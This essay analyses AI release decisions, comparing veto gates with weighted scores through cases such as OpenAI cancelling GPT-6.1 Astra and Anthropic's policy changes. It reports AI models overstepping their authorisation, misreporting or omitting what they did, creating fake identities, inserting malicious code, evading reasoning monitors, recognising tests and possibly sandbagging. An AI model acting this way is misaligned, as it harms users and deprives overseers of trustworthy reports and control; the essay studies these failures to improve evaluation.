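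The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal interview cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

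OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of how it reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation or on telling users what it had done (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026).

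The word "bar" suggests a gate, and the decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o. But a weighted score that weighted these two traits heavily could also have stopped the model. The improvements that Jain and the press mentioned were mostly in usefulness. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of a more useful product than that it refuses to let a good safety result offset a bad one.

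It is also unclear what standard applied. Jain's statement gives no scores, and the comparison with GPT-6 Astra could mean that a new model must do at least as well as the last one. That rule can be very strict. Under it, a new model that misrepresented its coding work twice as often as GPT-6 Astra would fail, even though it did so only half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier. The standard would also tighten after every unusually good model, including one that did well by luck or because it recognised the tests.

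The two failures warranted more concern together than separately, because users can often repair the damage when a model oversteps its task but admits it. If a model oversteps in 2% of tasks and conceals half of those cases, it oversteps unnoticed in 1% of tasks. Halving both rates would reduce that to 0.25%. A weighted sum doesn't reflect this combined effect, because a given improvement in honesty raises the score by the same amount however often the model oversteps. Separate gates don't reflect it either, since each checks only one of the two rates.

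The model's ability to work alone makes the problem worse. If it oversteps in 1 task in 200, a user who reviews the work after every 10 tasks has about a 5% chance of finding at least one violation in each batch, assuming the model reports honestly. If the user leaves it alone for 100 tasks, there is about a 39% chance that it oversteps at least once before anyone looks. So a rate that was acceptable in an earlier model may be too high for one that people supervise less.

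The cancellation was probably expensive. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI confirmed it a day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a bid for interest from investors and the public, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Their reaction makes a publicity stunt less likely, although a company can lose money on a decision and still gain a reputation for caution.

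Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra left users with GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on the older model's behaviour in simulations. According to Jackson, GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

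These results concern the same kind of fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Nobody has published results for both models on the same tests, so the results don't show that the two decisions were inconsistent. Outsiders also can't estimate how much the cancellation improved safety, because that depends on how much worse the cancelled model is than the one people continue to use.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

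OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jackson reported that the company would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while trying to repair the faults. On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety report on a different model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether Terra respects warnings, leaves an off-limits hacking target alone and avoids deceiving users. These tests cover problems similar to those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

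OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The card covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The card's main findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mostly compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the cancelled version.

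| Trait | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | about the same |
| Reporting its work | more likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Awareness of being tested | more signs of it |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | better at evading it in some tests |

OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and responded by changing which high-risk requests both new models refuse. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement. It had not released a model rated High for AI self-improvement before. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

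OpenAI does not seem to require a new model to match the previous one on every test. GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, and honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The decline may have been smaller this time, or the model may have stayed above a fixed minimum. OpenAI may also have counted the similar results on other alignment tests in the model's favour, or trusted the new safeguards to contain the problem. These explanations imply different rules, and the published comparison does not show which is correct.

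The company's response is easier to justify for jailbreaks, because refusing more high-risk requests reduces the same danger that weaker resistance to jailbreaks increases. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly repaired the damage.

The results that stayed the same may also be less reassuring than they look. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, since tests tend to become more misleading as models improve. The argument holds if models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a check catches 64% of unsafe models that don't recognise it, but only 5% of those that do, and wrongly fails 5% of safe models. A pass then lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by about 31% if unsafe models recognise the test half the time, but by only 12% if they recognise it 80% of the time. An unchanged score would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a newer model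 that is more likely to recognise the test.

GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for High biological capability, which would normally count in its favour because the tests measure a dangerous ability. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. OpenAI rated the model High anyway, so the lower scores did not weaken its safeguards for biology. A developer that included these tests in a weighted score would have given the model extra credit for doing worse.

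### Models that have not been released

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that some staff at AI companies doubted that certain unreleased models could be released safely. Like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, these doubts may reflect a problem before anyone has a test for it. Outsiders cannot easily weigh them without knowing which models the staff meant, what they had seen, and how often similar doubts had proved wrong.

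An unreleased model can also do harm, because the company may go on using it. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face had not been released. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe both inside the company and in users' hands, but said the "extremely high bar" was for shipping to users. A release gate protects customers from a model that oversteps its authority, but the company's staff and outsiders whose systems the model can reach depend on separate controls.

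Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions alone, because companies profit from having the best model on the market, and those that are behind have even more reason to ignore a warning. Governments would need access to the test results to do better. A regulator would still have to choose between gates and weighted scores, but it would not lose customers by stopping a release.

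### What outsiders can learn from these decisions

These cases are not a random sample. People hear about a release decision when a company announces that it has been careful or when something goes visibly wrong. They hear much less often about a model that was released despite a failed check and caused no problems. Suppose 40 models fail a check, and developers stop four and release 36. If the public hears only about the four stops and one release that ended badly, developers will seem to stop 80% of such models, when they actually stop 10%.

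Each kind of decision also leaves different evidence behind.

| Model | Decision | Possible mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | release | a miss | users' experience, which did so within days |
| Claude Opus 4 | release with safeguards | safeguards too weak or unnecessary | an attack, or many blocked harmless requests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | limited release | a false alarm | experience among the limited group |
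| GPT-6.1 Astra | cancellation | a false alarm | almost nothing, unless OpenAI releases it later |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | release | a miss | incidents in use |

Only the GPT-4o decision can be judged clearly, and it was a mistake to allow the release. If people judged release rules only by known mistakes, they would always conclude that the rules should be stricter, because mistakes in stopping a release stay hidden. GPT-6.1 Astra might have served its users well with closer supervision, or it might have done serious damage. OpenAI has the most evidence about this, but even its staff know only how the model behaved in tests and internal use.

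The accounts also have limits. OpenAI wrote its explanation of GPT-4o after the update had failed, when the testers' remarks were bound to look more significant than before. To know whether such remarks should block a release, the company would have to count how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the preceding year, so even a complete count would cover few cases. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has a short statement and press reports, but no record of who argued for release or how close the decision was.

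Despite these problems, the cases support a few conclusions, because a single case can disprove a general claim. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the claim that commercial pressure always wins, and Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 shows that a developer can act on a danger it has not confirmed. To learn how often the rules work, outsiders would need a record of every model that developers considered for release, including the tests each one failed and what the developer did in response. Developers could also run the same tests on a cancelled model and its replacement and publish both sets of results. For GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, that would show whether OpenAI fixed the deception or accepted more of it.

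## How a binding veto affects the people who run the tests

Outsiders would learn little from a public record of failed checks if a developer's staff avoided recording failures, and a veto gives staff a reason to avoid it. When one result can stop a release, the people who design, run and interpret that check know that a failure may lose their employer months of work and a great deal of money. If this pressure changes their results, the check becomes less valid and more unsafe models pass the gate.

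### How pressure changes a result

Staff can help a model pass without faking results. They can choose an easier test, put less effort into drawing out the model's full abilities, or interpret a borderline score in its favor. They can also look for faults in the test only when the model fails it.

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a check catches 64% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. The staff re-examine only the failures. The table compares staff who overturn a third of failures, whether or not the model is safe, with staff who are good at telling false alarms from real ones.

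| What the staff overturn | Unsafe models caught | Safe models wrongly stopped | How far a pass lowers the odds that a model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 5% | 62% |
| A third of all failures | 43% | 3% | 41% |
| 80% of false alarms and 10% of correct failures | 58% | 1% | 57% |

Re-examining failed tests can be worthwhile, and the law requires drug makers to do it. But people who need a pass will find it harder to tell a real fault in the test from a convenient excuse.

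A gate concentrates the pressure on results just below the threshold. If the gate is at 0.80, raising a result from 0.79 to 0.80 reverses the decision, whereas in a weighted score of five equal checks, the same change adds only 0.002 to the total and will rarely matter.

The pressure on testers also depends on whether the company knows how to fix a failure. If two months of work on better filters could fix it, the company may find that easier than arguing about the result. If nobody knows how to meet the requirement, arguing about the result is the only way to get the model released.

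### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. He helped develop the idea of such safety policies in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that he then led the rewrite that dropped the company's commitment to pause. He published his account as a personal view on the day of the change in February 2026.

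The old policy's higher thresholds covered more advanced help with weapons and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to mean the company would then have to protect its models from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause in development, perhaps for years, or a comparable slowdown. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

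Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little. He felt very strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on schedule. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Drake Thomas, another employee, also thought the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

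Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old rule's drawbacks. But his testimony is awkward for Anthropic, because it gives critics grounds to doubt the company's earlier findings that models had not crossed a threshold. His account is good evidence that staff felt pressure, but it does not establish that the pressure changed a result, and he names none that came out wrong.

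On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but after the change the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and stopping theft by technical employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have corrected an unreasonable requirement, or it may have loosened a gate so that a model could pass, and outsiders would struggle to tell which from the edit.

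### What the old rule achieved

Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic's models became more resistant to jailbreaks for the most dangerous uses than they would have without something like the old rule.

Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into the product and keep their cost down. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same protection. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. They cooperated because the requirement was public and leadership backed it, although Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

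The policy also had a useful side effect. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, when someone proposed changing a classifier, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

The effect on security was more mixed. The rule led Anthropic to concentrate on a few defenses against model theft, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, ordinary improvements. People working to pass a gate may neglect things that matter as much but that the gate doesn't measure.

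He concludes that such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The jailbreak requirement was achievable, so the pressure went into building the protection. The higher thresholds had no achievable response, so the pressure fell on the assessments instead. This is a problem for supporters of vetoes, because a veto matters most when a developer has no adequate safeguard against a danger.

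### Thresholds that are hard to apply

Pressure can influence testers more when the evidence is ambiguous. Karnofsky describes a wide grey zone in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high.

His main example is biology. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

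When test results are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. Suppose tests clear 30 of 100 models, show that 10 are dangerous and leave 60 undecided. A gate that requires proof of safety stops 70 models, while one that requires proof of danger stops 10. Anthropic required proof of safety for Claude Opus 4. At the time, failing meant applying safeguards that the company was able to build.

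A threshold's wording can leave just as much room for interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

A calculation in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows that the difference is large. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or roughly four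 to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. A company whose researchers had become three times as productive would therefore have crossed the threshold if it refers to researchers' productivity, but would be far below it if it refers to overall progress.

Better tests may not arrive in time to settle such questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

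Ambiguous results are a problem for weighted scores too, because they go into the total. Staff don't have to call such a result a pass or a failure, but they still have to put a number on it.

### The case for keeping the veto

People can change a weighted score without changing any test result. In the earlier example, a model scores 0.40 on deception and 0.95 on four other checks, and the cutoff is 0.80. If deception has a weight of 0.30 and the other checks share the rest, the total is 0.785 and the developer stops the model. If a committee lowers that weight to 0.25, the total is about 0.81 and the developer releases it. The committee could probably find a respectable reason for the change. To get the same model through a gate, it would have to halve the minimum score on the deception check, which would be much harder to explain.

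An overall judgement is harder still to check, because it has no weights to compare. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared later.

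In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the next report, from August. He thinks it concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. Neither criticism proves that anyone was aiming for a particular answer. But when no threshold separates one verdict from another, a weak argument can support a reassuring conclusion without anyone breaking a rule.

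Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, add that a veto works partly through reputation. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing a model would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and pausing would have been a credible sign of danger. They doubt that a company would face the same reaction if it admitted in a report that the risk was unacceptable but defended the release. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

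Mowshowitz's main objection is about trust. Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and one had dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". People relied on these statements when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. But a veto that a developer drops before it can stop anything gives outsiders no assurance, and they will trust the next one less. He also notes that public anger enforced the commitment, so a company that treats the anger as a reason to stop making commitments removes the enforcement.

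Without a veto, there may also be no moment at which anyone has to act. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and never sets off an alarm.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it believed it would then have lost the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under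 the old rule.

If they are right about that, the old rule had the drawbacks of a veto without the main benefit. Staff felt pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, although the company would probably have kept going anyway.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about Anthropic's change are often answering different questions.

| Question | Anthropic's difficulty | What could change the answer |
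|---|---|---|
| Should one failed check stop a release? | Staff feel pressure to find a pass | A practical way to respond to a failure, and more independent testers |
| Is the threshold clear enough to apply? | The evidence falls in a wide grey zone | Better tests, or an agreed burden of proof |
| Should one company bind itself when rivals do not? | A company that stops alone falls behind | A law that binds every developer |

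If a law bound every developer, stopping a release would no longer put one company behind its rivals, but testers would still know that a failed check could keep their employer from releasing a product. Some drug makers retested batches until they passed, even though the same regulator oversaw them all. Clearer thresholds would leave less room to interpret results hopefully, but they would not help a company whose rivals ignored them.

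A company can reject a unilateral pause and still keep some firm requirements. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has committed to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic can do this because it already has the safeguards.

Most of Anthropic's official reasons concern rivals, the political climate and unclear thresholds. Only the pressure on staff is an objection to vetoes themselves, and it applies mainly when there is no achievable way to fix a failure.

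Anthropic has since held back without a rule requiring it to. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei, the CEO, called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

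In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. It is debatable whether the six-week delay was long enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he still judged that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a security incident, so it reveals little about how Anthropic would treat an unwelcome test result.

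### What happened after the change

If the old rule discouraged Anthropic from reporting bad news, the company should have become more willing to report it once the rule was gone, and there is some evidence that it did. *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of one kind of risk from "very low" to "low" after its models were involved in security incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report after its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

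*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. That threshold is close to one that, according to Karnofsky, would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. The company might have found it much harder to make that announcement a year earlier.

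Other explanations are possible. The models had improved, the incidents were hard to ignore, and a company selling shares can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic was also slower than some outsiders to reach this conclusion. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold already looked crossed when Anthropic was saying only that it "may imminently" meet it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Crossing the research threshold still has consequences under the current policy, so some pressure probably remains.

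### Remedies and their limits

Developers can fix their thresholds before testing, which stops them from lowering them after a bad result. But staff can then choose an easier test or make less effort to draw out the model's abilities, so the developer needs to fix the test and the level of effort in advance too. It could also apply any rule change only from the next model onwards. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to meet its older security standard for Claude Opus 4 or acknowledge publicly that it was releasing the model without meeting it.

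Outside testers have less to lose from a failure, and METR's criticism of the February report is the kind that colleagues may find hard to make. But outside testers' independence depends on access and the right to publish. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only the company's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

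A developer that picks its own reviewers may also prefer lenient ones. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Karnofsky mentions a subtler conflict of interest: many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as potential reviewers and could become major donors to their organisations. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. This should help with missing evidence, but evaluators who work alongside staff every day may come to share their outlook.

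Separating the testers from the launch team protects them from pressure by the people with the most to gain from a pass. In 2025, Anthropic had its Alignment Stress-Testing Team write an internal review for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR could read the review. Such a team still works for the company that made the model, though, and its members may own shares in it. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for reporting violations, which gives testers some protection if their managers pressure them.

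Another remedy is the published override, which lets a named person release a model despite a failed check if they publish the failure and their reasons for going ahead. Testers can then record a failure without ending the project, so the pressure moves from the test result to the release decision, which outsiders can see. Suppose that ten models fail a check and the developer overrides eight of the failures. The public record shows that the gate stopped only two of the ten. If the staff had turned those eight failures into passes instead, the record would show only two failures, and the gate would appear to have stopped every model that failed.

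Whoever grants an override should not be responsible for the launch or the tests. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group but doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Trust only when an argument about rivals plays a major role. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler commitment, in which the board approves every model above a certain capability level.

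Overrides can become routine. Anthropic's original policy allowed an override only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed weaker safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Mowshowitz expects worse rivals to become an excuse for almost any release. Publishing each override doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders count how often developers use that excuse.

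None of these remedies deals with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The check then predicts harm less well, even if everyone involved is honest and independent. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A veto can make the problem worse if the developer keeps retraining a model until it passes, because the model may learn to do well on that test without becoming safer elsewhere. Keeping the deciding tests away from the people who train the model reduces this risk, but a capable model may recognise even an unfamiliar test.

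## Rules that combine minimum standards with weighing

A developer can reduce the pressure on its testers by letting only a few checks block a release and weighing the rest. In a *two-stage rule*, gates first remove every option that is unacceptable on its own, and a weighted score then ranks or judges those that remain. A sum with a floor is a simple version that uses the same results in both stages. The score can also include qualities that few people would use as a gate, such as how useful a model is.

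### The procedure on three versions of a model

Suppose a developer has trained three versions of a new model and wants to release one of them. It goes through four steps:

1. Before testing, it chooses two gates and sets a minimum score for each.
2. It also chooses weights for the other checks.
3. It runs all the checks and removes any version that misses a minimum or has no result on a gate.
4. It calculates a weighted score for the remaining versions and releases the best one, provided that it beats the current model's score of 0.80.

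| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with biological weapons (minimum 0.90) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Respect for restrictions (minimum 0.80) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Usefulness (weight 0.50) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Harmless requests answered (weight 0.30) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Factual accuracy (weight 0.20) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Weighted score | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
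| Decision | remove | release | do not release |

Version A has the highest weighted score, but the developer removes it because it ignores restrictions too often, so version B is chosen instead. If the developer had used a single weighted score, with half the weight on the two gated checks, it would have released version A.

Under this rule, a version gets no credit for how far it clears a gate, so version C gains nothing from being safer than version B on both gates. A developer that cares about the margin can count the gated results again in the weighted score. If those results make up 60% of the score, version C beats version B by 0.878 to 0.870. The change can't help version A, because the developer has already removed that version.

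### SAGE: a ceiling on harm, then usefulness

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a system for controlling AI models before and after release, and applies a two-stage rule to real models. The gate excludes models whose *harmful compliance* score is above a ceiling. An answer to a dangerous request scores 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise up to 1, depending on how specific, usable and convincing the harmful content is. The second stage ranks the remaining models by usefulness, the average of how well they help with harmless requests and how well they suggest safe alternatives when they refuse.

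For comparison, Eslamimehr also calculates a weighted score, with 45% of the weight on safety and the rest on helpfulness, safe alternatives and avoiding needless refusals.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Usefulness | Rank by weighted score | Rank with a ceiling of 0.034 | Rank with a ceiling of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
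| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0 | 0.98 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 | 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 5 | 5 | fails (5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.033 | 0.81 | 6 | 6 | fails (8) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.024 | 0.67 | 7 | 7 | fails (7) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.021 | 0.59 | 8 | 8 | fails (6) |

With the loose ceiling, all eight models pass and the order is the same as under the weighted score. With a ceiling of zero, only four pass, and Eslamimehr ranks the other four by safety alone. GPT-5.5 then drops from sixth to last, although it was as helpful with harmless requests as any model in the test.

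The four safest models were also the most useful, so the test provides little evidence about cases where safety and usefulness conflict, which is when the choice of rule matters.

The data are also sparse. Eslamimehr sent 84 requests to each of ten models and had other models grade the answers, but only 449 of 1,588 grading attempts succeeded. Two models had no graded answers on chemical and biological dangers, so Eslamimehr left them out of the ranking. The eight models in the table each had between 30 and 47 graded answers. If a model answered 30 dangerous requests, one fully harmful answer would give it a score of 0.033, which would exceed a ceiling of zero. A model that gave no harmful answers to 30 dangerous requests could still answer about 10% of such requests harmfully. The actual evidence is weaker than in this example because some of the graded requests were harmless.

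Eslamimehr thinks a model should need more than a test score to be released. Under SAGE, it also needs working monitoring, a way to restore the previous version, a security review and independent approval, and it must have no unresolved serious findings. The approval expires on a set date, or as soon as anyone makes a material change to the model. Eslamimehr specified these controls but did not try them on a real product.

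### AGO: block, review or observe

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an Italian consulting firm uses for clients. The system judges new versions of chatbots that use a company's own documents to answer questions. Each check has one of three roles. A failed "block" check stops the new version, and a failed "review" check requires a person to look at the case. The system also reports failed "observe" checks, but they don't affect the decision.

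Some failures always block release, even if someone has assigned the check the wrong role. They include leaks of personal data or passwords, forbidden phrases, and answers produced without the documents they were supposed to rely on. This protects against careless settings and makes it harder for a hurried team to downgrade an inconvenient check.

Missing evidence never counts as a pass. If a check produces no result, the system marks the case as impossible to evaluate or sends it to a person. It does the same with a garbled grade instead of converting it to a zero, because a zero would look like a real measurement of a very bad result.

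The system weighs results when it compares the new version with the old one. It takes a weighted average of the pass rates for different kinds of question and estimates the chance that the new version is worse by more than 3 percentage points. By default, it blocks the new version if that chance is at least 80% and sends it for review if the chance is at least 50% but below 80%. A good result in this comparison can't override a failed check in the "block" role.

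Zeloni and colleagues simulated this comparison with between 20 and 200 test questions. They ran 1,000 trials per setting, with the new version 5 points worse than the old one, equal to it or 5 points better. They compared a stricter profile, which sends a version for review at 40%, with a naive rule that approves any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the old one's.

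| True change in the new version | Approved by the naive rule | Approved by the stricter profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29% to 42% | 22% to 35% |
| None | 56% to 82% | 51% to 76% |
| 5 points better | 77% to 99.8% | 72% to 99.4% |

Even with 200 questions, the stricter profile approved 22% of the worse versions. The default profile sometimes did no better than the naive rule. A 5-point decline is hard to detect in samples of this size, so a developer shouldn't rely on such a comparison to catch a rare, severe failure.

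The system's rule on AI graders seems more useful for AI developers. A check that depends on an AI grader can't block a release until the firm has compared the grader with human judgements, ideally on at least 100 cases from the same field. On a public set of 1,200 answers, a cheap grader produced well-formed output every time, but scored a faithful answer higher than an unfaithful one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger grader did so 78% of the time, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best subject. Zeloni and colleagues did not publish results from their clients, so outsiders can't tell how well the whole system works in practice.

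### Nuclear safety: a limit, then a test of cost

British nuclear regulators have combined limits with weighing since the 1990s. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sorts risks into three regions. A risk above the upper boundary is unacceptable unless circumstances are exceptional. A risk below the lower boundary is broadly acceptable, and inspectors rarely ask for more. A risk between the two is "tolerable", meaning people will live with it for the sake of the benefits as long as the operator controls it properly. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives the boundaries as yearly risks.

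| Event | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

In the middle region, an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10. It would therefore normally expect an operator to spend £6 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject. An AI developer could use the same test to decide whether a model that has passed its gates needs another safeguard.

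Only the upper boundary's limits on radiation doses are legally binding, and the rest guide inspectors. A site above the boundary can keep operating if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the site down. Some sites store so much hazardous material that closing them would not remove the danger. An AI developer faces a similar problem if a model already in use would fail a new gate.

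Like AI developers, ONR has little experience of severe accidents to learn from. One main weakness of the comparison is that engineers can estimate the risk at a nuclear plant from the failure rates of its safety equipment, whereas nobody has comparable figures for the steps by which an AI model might contribute to an attack.

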